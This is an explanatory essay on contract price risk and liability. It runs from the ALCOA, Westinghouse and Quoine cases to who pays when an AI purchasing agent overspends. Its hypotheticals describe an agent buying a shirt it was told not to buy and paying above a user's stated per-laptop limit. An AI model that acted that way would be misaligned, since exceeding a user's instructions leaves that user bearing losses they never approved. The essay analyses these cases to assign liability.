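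The companies settled while an appeal was pending, and other courts have rarely followed the decision. Critics object that almost any seller with a large loss can say that nobody had imagined one so large. If that were enough, a buyer could never be sure of a price. But the facts in ALCOA's favour were unusually strong. The contract ran for many years, both sides had plainly tried to limit the risk, and the index had failed by a huge margin.

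The 1967 contract could have prevented the dispute with one more sentence, such as "If ALCOA earns less than 1 cent a pound over a full year, its actual costs replace the index."

A written note could have settled another part of the case. In July 1975 the heads of the two companies met in an aircraft hangar in Fort Wayne, and no one else was present by the end. ALCOA's chief executive remembered an agreement to replace the index with actual costs, while Essex's president remembered promising to think about it. The judge found both men credible, so ALCOA, which had to prove the agreement, lost on this point. An agent that negotiates by phone or chat should send the supplier a written summary and get a reply before relying on any change.

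### The Westinghouse uranium contracts

Westinghouse built nuclear power stations and often promised to supply their fuel. Its contract with Florida Power & Light, described in *Florida Power Light Company v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation*, covered a reactor, uranium at a fixed price for the first ten years and options for disposing of the used fuel. Westinghouse made similar promises to other utilities, but it hadn't bought most of the uranium it would need. The market price rose from less than $10 a pound in 1973 to about $26 in 1975, and soon passed $40.

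In September 1975 Westinghouse announced it wouldn't honour the contracts. Its customers sued, asking for the uranium at the agreed price or about $2 billion in damages. Westinghouse relied on section 2-615. It blamed the 1973 oil embargo and a secret cartel of uranium producers, and said nobody could have foreseen such prices.

The economist Paul Joskow argued in 1977 that Westinghouse had largely created its own problem by, in effect, betting that uranium would stay cheap. The rise wouldn't have hurt it much if it had bought the uranium when it signed the contracts, or had tied the price it charged to the market price.

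Most of the cases went to Judge Robert Merhige in Virginia. In 1978 he ruled that Westinghouse hadn't shown it should be excused, but he left damages open and pressed the companies to settle. Most customers did, for a mix of cash, uranium, and equipment and services on favourable terms. The settlements let Westinghouse stay in business and gave the utilities things they could use. They also left no detailed ruling for later courts to follow.

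Part of the litigation lasted over a decade. A trial judge excused Westinghouse from removing Florida's used fuel, but an appeals court reversed this in 1987. The trial court had also found that Florida "out-negotiated" Westinghouse, which the appeals court considered irrelevant because Westinghouse had signed freely.

If the contracts had tied the price to the market price of uranium, the utilities would have carried the risk, presumably in return for a lower starting price. Most of the risk would have disappeared if Westinghouse had promised to buy the uranium at once. Like Westinghouse, a laptop supplier can sell goods it doesn't have, so the agent should ask on Tuesday whether all 40 laptops are in the warehouse and write the answer into the order.

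### Hardship rules in civil-law countries

A company in the position of Westinghouse or ALCOA might have had more success in continental Europe, where many countries have a rule on hardship. The rule applies when events after signing make a contract far more burdensome but not impossible to perform. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the affected party must show that it couldn't reasonably have taken the event into account, that the event was beyond its control and that it hadn't accepted the risk.

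The remedies vary by country. Under article 1195 of the French Civil Code, the burdened party can ask for a renegotiation but must keep performing in the meantime. If the talks fail, a court can eventually revise the contract or end it. Section 313 of the German Civil Code lets the burdened party demand an adjustment, or end the contract if no reasonable adjustment is possible. In Italy, article 1467 lets the burdened party ask to end the contract, but the other side can prevent this by offering fair terms. China's Civil Code has a similar rule in article 533.

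English law has no such rule. Its doctrine of frustration ends a contract altogether if performance becomes impossible, illegal or radically different from what the parties agreed. Courts can't use it to raise the price to a fair level, which is one reason they seldom apply it.

The country probably makes no difference for an 8% rise in the price of laptops. The French standard is "excessively onerous", and no ordinary reading of that phrase would cover such a rise. French law also requires performance during renegotiation, so even a supplier with a good claim would have to deliver on Friday.

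### Trades made by software

Programs can make a contract at a price that no person has considered. Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program written mainly by Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors. In April 2017 a mistake by Quoine cut its systems off from outside price data. The exchange ran short of orders, and Quoine's software began to close out the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade.

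Boonen had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, which the program would use when it couldn't find enough other orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine's software accepted the fallback price on behalf of its customers, so B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its own terms made completed orders irreversible.

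Quoine argued that its customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 must have known it. B2C2's program couldn't know anything, so the majority asked what Boonen knew or believed, from when he wrote the program until the trades happened. He had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 and hadn't expected anyone to accept it by mistake. B2C2 won by four judges to one. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

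In an earlier Singapore case, *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall* (2005), a website listed laser printers worth S$3,854 each for S$66, and six friends ordered more than 1,600 of them. The court held that the sales were void because the buyers knew about the error.

The reasoning in *Quoine* is hard to apply to AI agents. The program in that case was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, so its programmer had in effect made the decision in advance. A user who writes "buy 40 laptops for at most $1,100 each" hasn't decided what to do if the supplier lists them at $10.80 by mistake. The agent may well recognise the error, and may even write in its log that the price must be wrong. It is an open question whether a court would treat the agent's knowledge as the user's. The safe course is for the agent to ask the supplier to confirm the price before ordering.

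Stock exchanges faced a similar problem on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, often because automated systems had traded against placeholder quotes that nobody expected to use. The exchanges and their regulator decided that afternoon to cancel trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the worst of the crash. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Someone who had sold a $40 share got it back only if the sale price was $16 or less.

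The exchanges could already cancel clearly erroneous trades, but traders didn't know in advance how extreme a price had to be for a trade to be cancelled. US regulators later reported that this uncertainty made some firms less willing to trade. In September 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission approved fixed thresholds, such as 30% in an event affecting more than 20 stocks. A supplier and a buyer who both use software could agree on a similar rule, such as a right to cancel within a day any order priced more than 30% away from the last published price.

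### When an AI agent buys the wrong thing

The trading cases concern a buyer and a seller. When an AI agent makes a purchase, the user can also end up in a dispute with the agent's provider, the bank or the card company.

The supplier's position is usually the strongest. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law that AI systems have no legal personhood in the US, so a court has to assign any liability to a user, developer, platform or other legal person.

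Payment law protects consumers well when someone pays without their authority. It does much less when the agent had authority and used it badly.

| What happened to the consumer | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone paid without authority | Usually bears at most $50 on a credit card, or on a debit card if they report its loss or theft within two business days | Usually bears at most €50 | Usually bears at most £35 |
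| The payment was authorised, but was much larger than they could reasonably have expected | No general right to a refund | Can claim a refund within eight weeks if they hadn't approved an exact amount and the payment went through the seller | Same as the EU |
| The agent chose badly within its limits | Depends mostly on the seller's returns policy | Can cancel most online purchases within 14 days | Same as the EU |

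The first row is a simplification. Suppose a consumer tells an agent to find a shirt but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. For debit cards, US rules generally don't treat a payment as unauthorised if the consumer gave someone the means to pay and that person exceeded their instructions, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop that person's payments. How this applies to software, or to the company behind it, is unsettled. For credit cards, one question is whether the agent appeared to have authority, and a shop that received valid card details would say that it did. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) also reports that debit and credit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing a payment.

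In the EU and the UK, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it. A consumer who approved a spending limit in advance will probably find it hard to argue that a payment below that limit was unauthorised or unexpectedly large. The 14-day right to cancel an online purchase also has exceptions, including flights and hotel bookings for particular dates.

*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives an example where these gaps matter. A user asks for a family holiday for at most $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment was authorised, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered. Card companies let customers dispute charges for goods that never arrive or don't match their description, but neither happened here.

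OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026. For now, the user has to approve every purchase, which avoids much of the problem. According to Wagman, the wallet's terms make merchants responsible for delivery and returns and preserve the usual card protections. Wagman says no rule yet determines who pays when an agent stays within its spending authority but misreads what the user wanted.

A user could try to claim against the AI provider, but providers' terms commonly cap their liability. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to software put on the market from 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a purely financial loss such as overpaying for a laptop.

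The firm in the laptop example has fewer protections than a consumer. The US debit card rules cover only personal accounts, and the 14-day right to cancel is for consumers. The $50 limit for credit cards covers business cards too, but a company with ten or more employee cards can agree to different terms. Banks in the EU and the UK can also agree with larger businesses that some of the payment rules won't apply.

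Some proposals would change who pays. A New York enforcement attorney, speaking on the panel PYMNTS reported, said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Wagman suggests assigning losses in advance, for example to whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. This resembles Posner and Rosenfield's test, but it would probably be easier to apply as a fixed rule than case by case. When card companies introduced chips, they made whichever party hadn't adopted the technology pay for certain kinds of fraud, so nobody had to investigate who was more careless. A similar rule could make the provider pay whenever an agent breaks a limit the user stated in writing, and the user pay when the instruction was vague.

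### What a signed record proves

A signed payment mandate is good evidence that the user approved certain limits and that nobody has altered them since. It can't show that the agent understood the user or looked for the best offer.

The shirt example comes from Aashis Luitel's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, 2026), which explains why accurate records may not settle a dispute. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the AI provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment company has a record of the charge, but none of these records connects the charge to the task. The shop never saw the instruction and may have accepted an access token that the user approved weeks earlier for other purchases.

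Luitel proposes that the provider sign a record linking the user's account, the agent and the task. The provider would keep the original request and turn it into limits that other companies' systems can enforce. The user would approve these limits before the agent starts. The companies would check the limits before each action and keep records that reveal any later changes. If the agent bought the shirt anyway, an investigator could compare the request, the limits and the order to find where the mistake happened.

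The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying the agents' authority. Luitel notes, however, that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the different companies involved.

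### Who pays the $3,200

For the laptops, the answer depends mostly on when the price rose and what the parties had written down by then.

| What happened | Who probably bears the $3,200 | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent signed at $1,000, and the supplier then asked for $1,080 | The supplier | The signed order |
| The March agreement applied, and the index rose 10% | The firm bears $2,800 and the supplier $400 | The clause and the two index figures |
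| The agent bought at $1,080 when the user had written "about $1,000" and set a $45,000 ceiling | The firm | A price limit per laptop |
| The agent bought at $1,080 when the user had written "never more than $1,000 each" | The firm owes the supplier, but may have a claim against the AI provider | The instruction, the agent's log and the provider's terms |
| The agent signed at $1,000 and later accepted $1,080 without asking | Unclear | A term in the contract that only a named person can approve changes |

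In the third case, the firm could argue that "about $1,000" didn't include $1,080. The provider would point to the ceiling, and the firm would struggle to respond unless it had recorded why it chose that figure.

The agent's failure is clearest in the fourth case, but the firm may still be unable to recover its money. The supplier never saw the instruction and delivered what the agent ordered, and the provider's terms may limit the firm's claim to less than $3,200. A firm that buys often through an agent should negotiate the provider's liability before it starts, for example by asking for a term requiring the provider to repay any amount spent above a written limit. If the provider refuses, the firm can put the same limit in the payment mandate, so that any payment above $40,000 fails.
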